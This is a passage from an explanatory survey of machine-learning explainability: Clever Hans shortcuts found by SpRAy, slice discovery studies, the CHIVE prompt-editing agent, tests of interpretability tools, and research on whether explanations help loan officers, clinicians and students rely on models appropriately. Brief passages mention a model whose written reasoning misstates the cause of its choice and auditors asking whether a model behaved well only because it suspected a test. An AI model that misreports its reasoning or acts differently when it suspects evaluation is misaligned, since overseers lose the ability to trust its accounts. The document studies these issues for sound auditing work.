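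Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection of photographs. For horses, it found four groups of maps. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two highlighted a copyright tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this tag, and the people who built and used the benchmark had not noticed it. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after the researchers removed the tag from its photograph, and it classified a car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto the car's photograph.

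The classifier scored 80.45 on horses, close to the 81.60 of a neural network that relied on the animals themselves, so the scores did not reveal the flaw. Grouping the errors might not have helped either, because the classifier got many of the tagged photographs right. SpRAy groups images by how the model reaches its answer, which can expose a bad rule before anyone has seen it fail.

The horse example is weaker evidence for SpRAy than it looks, because the researchers had already found the tag by inspecting individual maps. More convincingly, SpRAy showed that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue strips that the software had added to make photographs square. Manual inspection of the maps had missed this. Changing how the software filled the strips strongly affected the network's output.

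*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the maps in two dimensions for a person to inspect. SpRAy works best when the model relies on something compact, like a tag. Delzer and Bender report that it works poorly on complex features and very small groups. In one of their datasets, the spurious signal for blond hair was the person's gender, which a network can infer from beards, make-up, hairstyles and chin shape, so the maps highlight different features and don't form a single group.

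### Slice discovery

Slice discovery starts from the model's errors instead. A slice is a set of inputs with something in common, such as photographs of stop signs in snow. A slice discovery method represents each input as a list of numbers, taken from the model's internal values or from another network, and looks for clusters that contain many errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that several earlier methods only find the clusters, leaving people to guess what the inputs share. Domino (2022) also suggests a description of each cluster. It uses CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same space, to find phrases that lie close to the cluster.

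A description is useful only if the model really does worse on the inputs it describes. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with the measure

$$\text{Gap}(f, \Phi) = \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on } D - \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on } \Phi ,$$

where $D$ contains all images of one kind of object and $\Phi$ contains those that match the description. They called a description correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points.

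Fifteen computer-science students with some training in machine learning each looked at 12 sets of 20 photographs. The model was meant to detect objects such as giraffes, skis and broccoli. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. The students didn't know which was which. For each set, they described a group of photographs on which they thought the model did badly, and marked the ones that fitted their description. The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each description, and found enough to test 136 of the 180.

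| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

This is close to a fair test of edge-case search, because the same people worked with and without the tools. Domino clearly helped. PlaneSpot's advantage over a random sample of errors could be due to chance, and people wrote a correct description about a third of the time from the random sample alone.

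Descriptions that fitted most of a slice were no more likely to be correct than descriptions in general. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs from Domino or PlaneSpot fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions from the two programs. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the programs select inputs with many errors, so a slice can contain a group's failures and leave out its successes. If the bank's program collected ten refused seasonal workers who would have repaid, the slice would look alarming even if the model had judged hundreds of other seasonal workers correctly.

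People also interpret the same slice differently. Three students described each slice, and they all agreed on only 25% of the slices from the two programs and gave three different descriptions for 30%. People act on these descriptions. A car company that believes its detector misses stop signs in snow might collect more snowy photographs or delay its launch in cold regions. If the belief is false, the effort is wasted, and retraining may make the model worse for other groups. The study measured how often people had a sound basis for acting, but not whether they went on to fix the model.

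Later work tries to reduce these problems. *Divisi* (2025) replaces the fixed list of slices with a search that the analyst can steer. Its developers watched 13 data scientists use it. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to choose which errors a person should check for a shared pattern. On several slices of a toxic-comment detection task, the best methods reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. *CB-SLICE* looks for slices among the concepts of a concept bottleneck model. This connects each slice to the model's decisions, but the method works only with concept bottleneck models.

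It is still hard to tell which method is best. *HiBug2* (2025) points out that error slices have no ground truth, because people divide the same data in different ways. *GH-ESD* (2025) partly addresses this with a benchmark in which experts marked slices in the real failures of object detectors. Methods can be scored on how well they find those slices, but the scores are little help in judging whether they find slices the experts overlooked.

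### CHIVE: an agent that edits prompts

Clustering and slice discovery both search an existing dataset. *FailureAtlas* (2025) argues that this leaves gaps in coverage and makes it hard to isolate the cause of a failure. It generates new prompts to search for failures in image generators. *Would this change your answer?*, which researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme published in August 2026, describes CHIVE, a pipeline that combines real prompts with generated ones. CHIVE finds odd behaviour in a language model's responses to existing prompts, then edits those prompts to find the cause.

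1. Sample: CHIVE runs the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Screen: another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour. If the behaviour appears in at least 30% of them, the screener writes a yes/no question that can detect it in a single response.
3. Investigate: an agent edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how the rate of "yes" answers changes. It runs 5 to 15 of these experiments, some of them to test rival explanations.
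4. Verify: a separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard weakly supported cases.

An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 in fees for the Claude models, not counting the cost of running the model under study. One run on 4,714 prompts cost about $3,300 and produced 1,736 investigations. The researchers also got successful investigations from a cheaper model for less than a tenth of the price.

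In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script that animates rain. The script's randomNum function, which has parameters named max and min, multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

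| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with max and min | 87% |
| Parameters renamed a and b | 3% |
| Only min renamed | 7% |
| Only max renamed | 17% |
| Parameters renamed upper and lower | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain the parameters | 73% |
| Request to find bugs | 43% |

The names apparently led Gemma to assume that max was the largest possible result. The error was common only when both names were present, and other names that suggest limits had a weaker effect. The surrounding script made almost no difference. The agent also rejected the idea that Gemma was leaving out a bug to be polite, because the error persisted when the user asked about bugs. This conclusion is less secure, since asking halved the error rate.

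The researchers don't treat the agent's written explanations as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They rely on the measured results instead. From each investigation they take up to four claims of the form "this edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points". If the rate was $r$ before the edit and $r'$ after it, the label is

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } |r' - r| \geq 0.50, \\ \text{false} & \text{if } |r' - r| \leq 0.15, \\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

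A rate near 50% from 30 responses has a standard error of about 9 points, so the wide gap between the thresholds reduces the effect of chance on the labels. Renaming both parameters moved the rate by 83 points, so that claim is labelled true, while removing the rest of the script moved it by only about 6, so that claim is labelled false. The request to find bugs moved the rate by about 43 points, which is between the thresholds, so that claim gets no label.

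CHIVE can also find cases where a model's written reasoning gives the wrong cause for its answer. A user asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

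### Whether internal tools help to predict behaviour

The researchers also used the labelled claims to test explanation tools. If a tool reveals why a model behaved as it did, its users should be better at predicting which edits will change the behaviour. The researchers gave a language model the original conversation and one claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, the language model could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three tools had helped investigators in some auditing games. The table gives AUCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

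| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions noticeably worse. The result was the same with a second model under study, with more tool calls, and after an AI agent had spent a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool.

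The tools changed the predictors' answers about as often for the worse as for the better. In one case, Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc" although the user had named no channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's text mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, it had leaned towards the right answer.

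The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but these were already visible in the conversation. The predictor needed the link between them. Among 479 true claims, the researchers found only three for which the text the predictor had requested from the natural-language autoencoder stated that link.

The test has three main limits. The tools were read-only, because a predictor that could edit the prompt or the activations would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result. This excludes some of the stronger uses of internal access. The test also used only natural behaviours, which are usually caused by an ordinary part of the prompt, while a planted behaviour often leaves something in the activations that has no source in the prompt, such as a secret word. Finally, the task is a proxy, since anyone who can run the model can check these claims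 directly.

Internal tools matter most where no clean edit exists. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test, but it can be very hard to write a dangerous scenario that seems real. The announcement of *Would this change your answer?* recommends treating causal claims that rest on these tools as "suggestive evidence" for now. A comment published with the announcement's forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, calls the result a fair test and a reason to think less of the tools, but not a test of the strongest case for them.

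One could reply that internal tools are meant to suggest causes rather than choose between them. The researchers tested this on four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with natural-language autoencoders, including the unexpected replies in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause within its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. So once someone had noticed these behaviours, they may not have needed the tool to think of the causes. The tool could still help an auditor notice a behaviour, which the researchers didn't test.

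### Using an edge case, and finding none

A confirmed edge case can become a regression test, a stored check that developers repeat on every new version of a model. The bank could keep a few hundred seasonal workers' applications with known outcomes and refuse to install any version that misjudges more than a set share of them. A CHIVE investigation already provides the prompt, yes/no question and comparison rate that such a test needs. The test should include variants, since a model could learn to handle max and min correctly and still fail on upper and lower.

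Developers can also collect more training data for the group. This may also help overlapping groups, as *HiBug2* found that repairing one slice also improved performance on slices that overlapped with it. If the data doesn't exist or retraining fails, the remaining option is to limit the model's use. The bank could send every seasonal worker's application to a loan officer, which would affect only one application in 200.

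A search that finds nothing is much less useful. Suppose the model checker reads 1,000 random applications, compares them with their outcomes and finds no mistakes about seasonal workers. Such mistakes occur in 0.2% of all applications, so a sample of this size has a $0.998^{1000}$ chance, about 13%, of containing none. The checker can conclude with 95% confidence only that the mistakes occur in fewer than about 0.3% of applications, and this limit holds only if future applicants resemble the sample.

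Clustering, slice discovery and CHIVE don't provide even that kind of limit, because they don't examine a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. Each can also miss some faults entirely. Slice discovery can't find a group that is missing from the dataset, such as seasonal workers. CHIVE doesn't investigate behaviours that appear in fewer than 30% of the responses to a prompt, so it would miss dangerous advice that a model gave one time in ten. In the main experiments it also cut responses off at 500 tokens, so it couldn't find faults that appear only later in a long answer.

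## Whether explanations help people trust a model when they should

A loan officer has to accept or override a model's recommendation before anyone knows whether the applicant would repay. Explanations are meant to help the officer tell good recommendations from bad ones. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments, and on most tasks the explanations made little difference.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

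Trust is an attitude towards a model, and reliance is what a person does with its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments and warn against inferring one from the other. People may trust a model because it agrees with them, or follow a model they distrust because they have to. Whether they should trust or rely on a model depends on how often it is right and in which cases. The husky experiment measured only trust, since the students never had to act on the classifier's predictions.

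Measuring appropriate reliance takes two rates. The agreement rate $\alpha$ is the share of the model's correct answers that a person accepts. The recovery rate $\rho$ is the share of its wrong answers that the person replaces with correct ones. If the model is right in a share $p$ of cases, the person's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\rho .$$

Suppose the bank's model gives a loan officer 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right.

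| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden, out of 20 | 12 | 8 |
| All recommendations followed | 80 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 84 |

The explanations make the officer follow the model more often but don't change the officer's accuracy. Agreement with the model's correct predictions rises from 90% to 95%, while recovery from its wrong ones falls from 60% to 40%. The model is right four times as often as it is wrong, so each point gained in agreement offsets four points lost in recovery.

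An explanation that merely persuades people to follow a model can raise their accuracy if the model is good. An officer who is right 65% of the time alone would reach 80% by following every recommendation from a model that is right 80% of the time, without checking them. Many researchers therefore look for complementary performance, where the person and the model together do better than either alone.

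Agreement with the model can also be a coincidence, because the officer might have made the same decision without it. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before they saw the model's. This lets researchers focus on cases where the two answers differed, and count how often people switched to correct advice and how often they kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong.

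Neither rate judges a single decision fairly. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two identical loan applications for which the model gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice counts as appropriate in only one case, although nobody could have told them apart. They prefer to ask whether people follow the model when it is more likely than they are to be right.

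### The value of an explanation for a decision

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equal, but a default may cost the bank far more than a lost customer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, instead value an explanation by the gain in expected payoff that it makes possible. Let $u(a, s)$ be the payoff from taking action $a$ when the true state of affairs is $s$. An ideal reasoner knows how the available information $X$ relates to $s$ and always picks the best action. With that information, and without it, the ideal reasoner's expected payoffs are

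$$R_X = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid x]\Bigr], \qquad R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)] .$$

Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

- **Theoretic value**, $R_X - R_\varnothing$, is the most that anyone could gain by using the information about each case.
- **Human-complementary value**, $R_X - R_{A^H}$, is the part of that gain still available once people's own decisions are taken into account. $R_{A^H}$ is what the ideal reasoner could achieve by seeing only the decisions $A^H$ that people make without the explanation.
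- **Behavioural value**, $B - B_{\neg E}$, is the change in people's actual average payoff when they receive the explanation.

One example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, an unnecessary biopsy is worth 0, and doing nothing is worth 0.5. Suppose half of all patients have a shadow on their X-ray. Of these, 70% have the disease, compared with 10% of the other patients.

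Without the X-rays, the best policy is never to order a biopsy, which has an average payoff of 0.50. An ideal doctor who sees the X-rays orders a biopsy for every patient with a shadow, and the average payoff is ½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.60. The theoretic value is therefore 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Suppose that real doctors see the X-ray and a model's prediction but notice only half of the shadows. Their average payoff is 0.55. An ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions could do no better, so the human-complementary value is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05.

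If heatmaps help the doctors notice 80% of the shadows, the doctors' payoff rises to 0.58 and the behavioural value is 0.03. But if the heatmaps also lead them to order biopsies for 20% of the patients without a shadow, the payoff falls to 0.54 and the behavioural value to −0.01, even though the doctors find more disease.

The ideal doctor gains nothing from the heatmap in either case. Guo and colleagues prove that this holds for any explanation computed from the input and the prediction, since it can't add information about the patient. An explanation can help only people who don't make full use of the information they already have. That includes every real doctor, but how much an explanation helps depends on what each one would otherwise have missed.

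Using real chest X-ray data and the same payoffs, Guo and colleagues estimated a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff a doctor could get without the X-rays. Explanations from LIME, from SHAP and from similar past cases each carried much less of this information than the X-rays and other patient data did, so a doctor who looked only at the explanation would miss most of the available gain.

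### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of its explanation. The participants were university students in science and engineering, paid for each correct answer.

In the first experiment, 27 students solved up to 16 visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. They answered alone, then saw a model's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was either a short text by a language model or a saliency map. They could change their answer at each stage.

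| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate after seeing the model's prediction, but they became more confident only after reading the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy. The explanation didn't help them catch the model's errors either, as their accuracy on puzzles the model got wrong was 33.7% both before and after they read it. Some of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time, because nobody took a third look without an explanation.

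The second experiment split 100 other students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles. The researchers chose puzzles so that the model was right on six and wrong on four. The group without the model scored 24.6%, and the four groups with it scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. The differences among those four groups could be due to chance. Copying all of the model's answers would have earned 60%.

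Students who read a language model's explanations accepted 84.2% of its correct answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its errors. Another group, who saw the probability that a model gave to each option, accepted 75.8% of correct answers and recovered from 37.5% of errors. The explanations may have hidden errors, but the difference in recovery narrowly missed statistical significance. The two groups also used different models, and the researchers selected the puzzles separately for each group.

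The third experiment used ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. It had 80 participants in four groups of 20, and the model was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Shown with the prediction | Agreement when the model was right | Recovery when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
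| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanations improved both rates, and only the students who saw them scored above the 60% they would have got by copying the model's answers. But they still left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected. The advantage in accuracy is large for such small groups. The evidence on recovery is less clear because the paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, and one set was probably pasted in by mistake.

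Cohen and colleagues offer several reasons why the results may differ between the tasks. A reader has to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes and positions, whereas a logic question and its explanation are both in words. The explanations also came from different models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet explaining the puzzles and the newer ChatGPT-5 explaining the logic questions. The probabilities may have been less useful for the logic questions because ChatGPT-5 was often very confident in wrong answers.

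Another possible reason is a difference in the prompts, which are in the paper's appendix. The researchers asked the language model to explain its best choice for the puzzles, but to comment on all four answers for the logic questions. A student working on a logic question could therefore compare the case for the recommended answer with the case for the others. The experiments can't show which of these differences mattered.

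### Evidence from larger studies

Many earlier studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that in those studies the model alone did better than the person and model together, so people could have improved just by deferring to it. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions.

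On all three tasks, people who saw the model's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the model alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their results. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the confidence score and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words behind the prediction. Explaining the recommended answer tended to improve accuracy when the model was right and, for beer reviews and LSAT questions, to reduce it when the model was wrong. The loan officer's table shows a similar pattern.

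Book reviews were a partial exception, because highlighting improved participants' accuracy by 5% on those the model got wrong. Most people could judge these reviews correctly by themselves, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's obvious mistakes taught participants to be wary of it.

Guo and colleagues re-analysed the review data and found that most of the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. They also re-analysed an earlier study of fake hotel reviews, in which people alone did little better than chance and the model was right 87% of the time. LIME heatmaps raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so much of the gain probably came from people deferring to the more accurate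 model.

This affects experts too. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of respiratory failure. They were about 73% accurate without a model. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with heatmaps.

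The clinicians also saw predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. These models lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, a loss the clinicians could have avoided by ignoring the predictions. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but did not help the clinicians regain their lost accuracy.

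In a smaller study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review. The further rise to 88.5% with the map was not statistically significant.

Building a readable model doesn't solve the problem either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Only some participants could see the model's weights, and the model used either two or eight features. For the main comparisons, every version made the same predictions.

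People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, and in the first experiment they also said they were more confident in its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people followed the hidden eight-feature model, although everyone would have done better on average by following the model.

The model greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not, apparently because the extra detail distracted them from the odd layout. This disadvantage almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. People who could see the weights also corrected mistakes better when they had to estimate every price before seeing the model. Raees and Papangelis likewise report that designs that make people think before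 accepting advice helped, whereas explanations based on features or similar examples had no effect.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with a model did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the model. Explanations made no significant difference. Relative skill mattered much more. When people were better than the model, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, and when the model was better, the combination did worse than the model alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the model.

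Explanations may help when people also get feedback, an effect this average could hide. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the same experiments and recorded whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations without this feedback, the person and model together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When people had both, the pair did better by 0.30, although the range of plausible values includes zero. With feedback, people might learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes.

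Only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and no experiment had varied only the feedback. Bansal and colleagues' participants received feedback after every review and beat both the model and unaided people, but they did equally well without explanations. So a positive result in a study that provides both doesn't show that the explanations helped. A loan officer would also have to wait months or years for feedback, and would never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

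### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Most of these results fit Fok and Weld's proposal that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. Suppose a model claims that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can check the claim only by solving the maze. If the model draws its path, the person can trace it quickly and solve only the mazes where the path runs through a wall. Together, the person and the model can then do better than either alone, even if the model is less accurate than the person.

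Highlighting part of a text makes some answers easier to check than others. A reader can confirm Einstein's birthplace at once if the model highlights a sentence that states it in a trusted source. But if the model classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise, the reader still has to look for criticism in the rest of the review.

On this account, faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help someone make a decision. For example, an argument for an answer to a logic question may be sound even if the model reached the answer in some other way. Someone debugging the model, though, would still need to know what produced the answer.

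Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results. In five of them, explanations clearly produced complementary performance, meaning that people and the model together did better than either alone. These are also the only five that Fok and Weld class as letting people verify the model's answer. Three other results showed complementary performance, but predictions with confidence scores achieved it without explanations. The match between the two groups of five is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the results after they were known. A stronger test would measure how long people need to check an answer with and without the explanation, and then use that to predict which explanations will help.

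Cohen and colleagues' experiments fit Fok and Weld's account, though imperfectly. A student can check an argument against the wording of a logic question more easily than they can check a paragraph against a visual pattern. However, Fok and Weld say the expert explanations of LSAT questions in Bansal and colleagues' study did not allow verification, so they would need to explain why ChatGPT-5's explanations worked better.

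A thought experiment by Fok and Weld suggests an answer. If a maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest, the path to the recommended exit doesn't show that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit from seeing the shortest path to each exit. ChatGPT-5's comments on all four answers may have worked this way. But explaining the two most likely answers did not help when Bansal and colleagues tried it. Their experts had written an argument for each answer, whereas ChatGPT-5 described how each one related to the question, which could have exposed the answer's weaknesses. Nobody has yet tested this difference by itself.

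The clinicians' results are harder to explain with Fok and Weld's account. A heatmap over the bones doesn't verify a diagnosis, so the account correctly predicts that it would not make the clinicians and the model a strong team. But Fok and Weld also allow that an explanation can help by revealing an obvious flaw in the model's reasoning, and these heatmaps revealed one but didn't help much. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what the heatmap means. Someone who doesn't know that a model can infer age from bone density may see only a slightly misplaced patch of colour.

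Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't let anyone verify the answer. In the biopsy example, a shadow doesn't prove disease, but a heatmap that helps doctors notice more shadows can still improve their decisions. If Berger and colleagues are right about feedback, people can also learn from experience when to distrust a model, even if they can't check any single answer. How easily people can check an answer is therefore a good guide to whether an explanation will help, but explanations can probably help without such checks.

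A loan officer can't check whether an applicant will repay, but can check some of the facts behind a model's recommendation. If an explanation shows that a recommendation to refuse the loan depends on an unpaid debt of $20,000, the officer can ask for proof that the applicant has since paid it off. If the debt is still unpaid, the explanation does little to help the officer decide whether it justifies a refusal.

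## Who relies on explanations in practice

Researchers often test explanations on professionals, but in organisations the most common readers may be the engineers who built the model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) draws this conclusion from two sets of interviews with roughly 50 people from about 30 organisations.

About 20 of the interviewees were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. They wanted help finding inputs on which a model performs badly, warnings when incoming data drifts away from the training data, reasons to give customers, and evidence for internal audits. Fiddler Labs, which sells software for explaining models, led these interviews, so it had an interest in hearing about such needs.

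The other 30 or so described what their organisations had deployed. Feature attribution was the most common method, usually as Shapley values, and nobody reported deploying a global explanation. The paper lists eight selected uses. In five, the explanations went to machine-learning engineers, and in the other three they went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None went to the people affected by the model's decisions.

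Bhatt and colleagues heard several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. The explanations often conflicted with what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model had learned spurious correlations. Some took too long to compute to show a waiting customer, and some could leak private information. Many organisations were also unclear about what they wanted an explanation for.

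In all three uses by professionals, the organisation judged its explanations by completeness, meaning whether the attributions add up correctly. SHAP values always do, so a loan officer could receive explanations that pass this test and still make no better decisions.

The interviews don't show how common each use is. Most of the organisations in the second set belonged to one non-profit network, the Partnership on AI, and about a third of the people in that set worked for universities, civil-society groups or think tanks. The study also predates the wide use of language models.

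More recent evidence from British finance suggests that many firms now depend on models their own engineers didn't build. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material to their business, up from 35% in 2024.

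Only 24% of firms said they understood AI systems from outside suppliers in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI in a 2024 survey had only a "partial understanding" of it.

The firms reported these figures themselves, and only 105 completed the full 2026 survey. The figures also don't measure who reads explanations, so we can't tell from them whether engineers are still the main users. But when a bank buys a model, the engineer who could debug it works outside the bank.

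### Why job titles are a poor guide

Tomsett and colleagues group people by role into creators, decision-makers, examiners and the people affected, which is a useful start. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that a role mixes up what people know with what they need. A doctor and a patient both use a medical model's output, but the doctor has to compare it with clinical expectations, while the patient may want to explain the decision to family members. An auditor may want the same feature-by-feature detail as an engineer without having the engineer's training. People's needs also change as they get used to a model.

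Suresh and colleagues describe people by three types of knowledge. Formal knowledge comes from textbooks and courses, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each can concern machine learning, the field the data comes from, or the wider social setting. They also divide people's needs into three levels: long-term goals, shorter-term objectives that serve those goals, and the immediate tasks a person carries out.

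A loan officer with 20 years' experience may know that seasonal workers' incomes fall sharply every winter and recover every spring, without knowing anything about decision trees. The bank's model checker may understand the mathematics of SHAP but have never met a borrower. If an explanation shows that a low January income counted heavily against a fruit picker, the loan officer is more likely to see the mistake. Both share the goal of a reliable model and the objective of finding groups that it misjudges, but the officer's task might be to compare two applications, while the checker's is to run a test on thousands.

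Suresh and colleagues applied their scheme to 58 papers about interpretability and found that it could consistently describe the people in them. This shows that the categories fit the literature, but not that explanations designed using those categories work better.

### What different groups do with explanations

With that caution about roles, the main groups differ in what they ask and what they can do with the answer.

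| Group | Typical question | What they receive | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Why does the model fail on these inputs? | Attributions, counterfactuals, similar training examples | What to change in the data or the model |
| Independent validators | Is the model sound enough for its purpose? | The developers' documentation and the results of their own tests | Whether to recommend approval, and with what limits |
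| Loan officers, clinicians and other professionals | Should I follow this recommendation? | The main factors or a heat map for one case | Whether to follow or override the model |
| Supervisors and auditors | Does the organisation control its models? | Model records and validation reports | Whether to press for changes |
| Language-model safety teams and government testers | Does the model have a dangerous or hidden tendency? | Written reasoning, test results and, with white-box access, evidence from activations | Whether to release, retrain or restrict the model, or what to advise |

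Developers are in the best position to test an explanation, because they can change an input and run the model again. Their typical mistake is to treat agreement with an expert as the aim. Bhatt and colleagues report that many organisations consider it essential to minimise the gap between an expert's intuition and the model's explanation. A team can close that gap by correcting the model, but it can also switch to an explanation method whose output looks more sensible, which makes the explanation more plausible and leaves the fault in place. Pressure from senior staff can encourage this. One research scientist said that they "strongly advised and marketed" explainability, and Bhatt and colleagues add that it sometimes became a box to tick.

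Professionals usually see one case at a time, but they bring useful experience. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which medical practitioners asked for an "AI primer". These practitioners already knew from other clinical technology that a model's output would sometimes be wrong, and they could suggest cases to test it on. An explanation on a screen does not let them run those tests.

Some organisations have experts check explanations before users see them. This protects users from confusing output, but it could remove the most useful warnings. If a bank's model refuses an applicant because of the version number of the form, an expert may discard the explanation as nonsense, and the loan officer will see only a refusal. The expert's objection helps only if someone passes it on to the developers.

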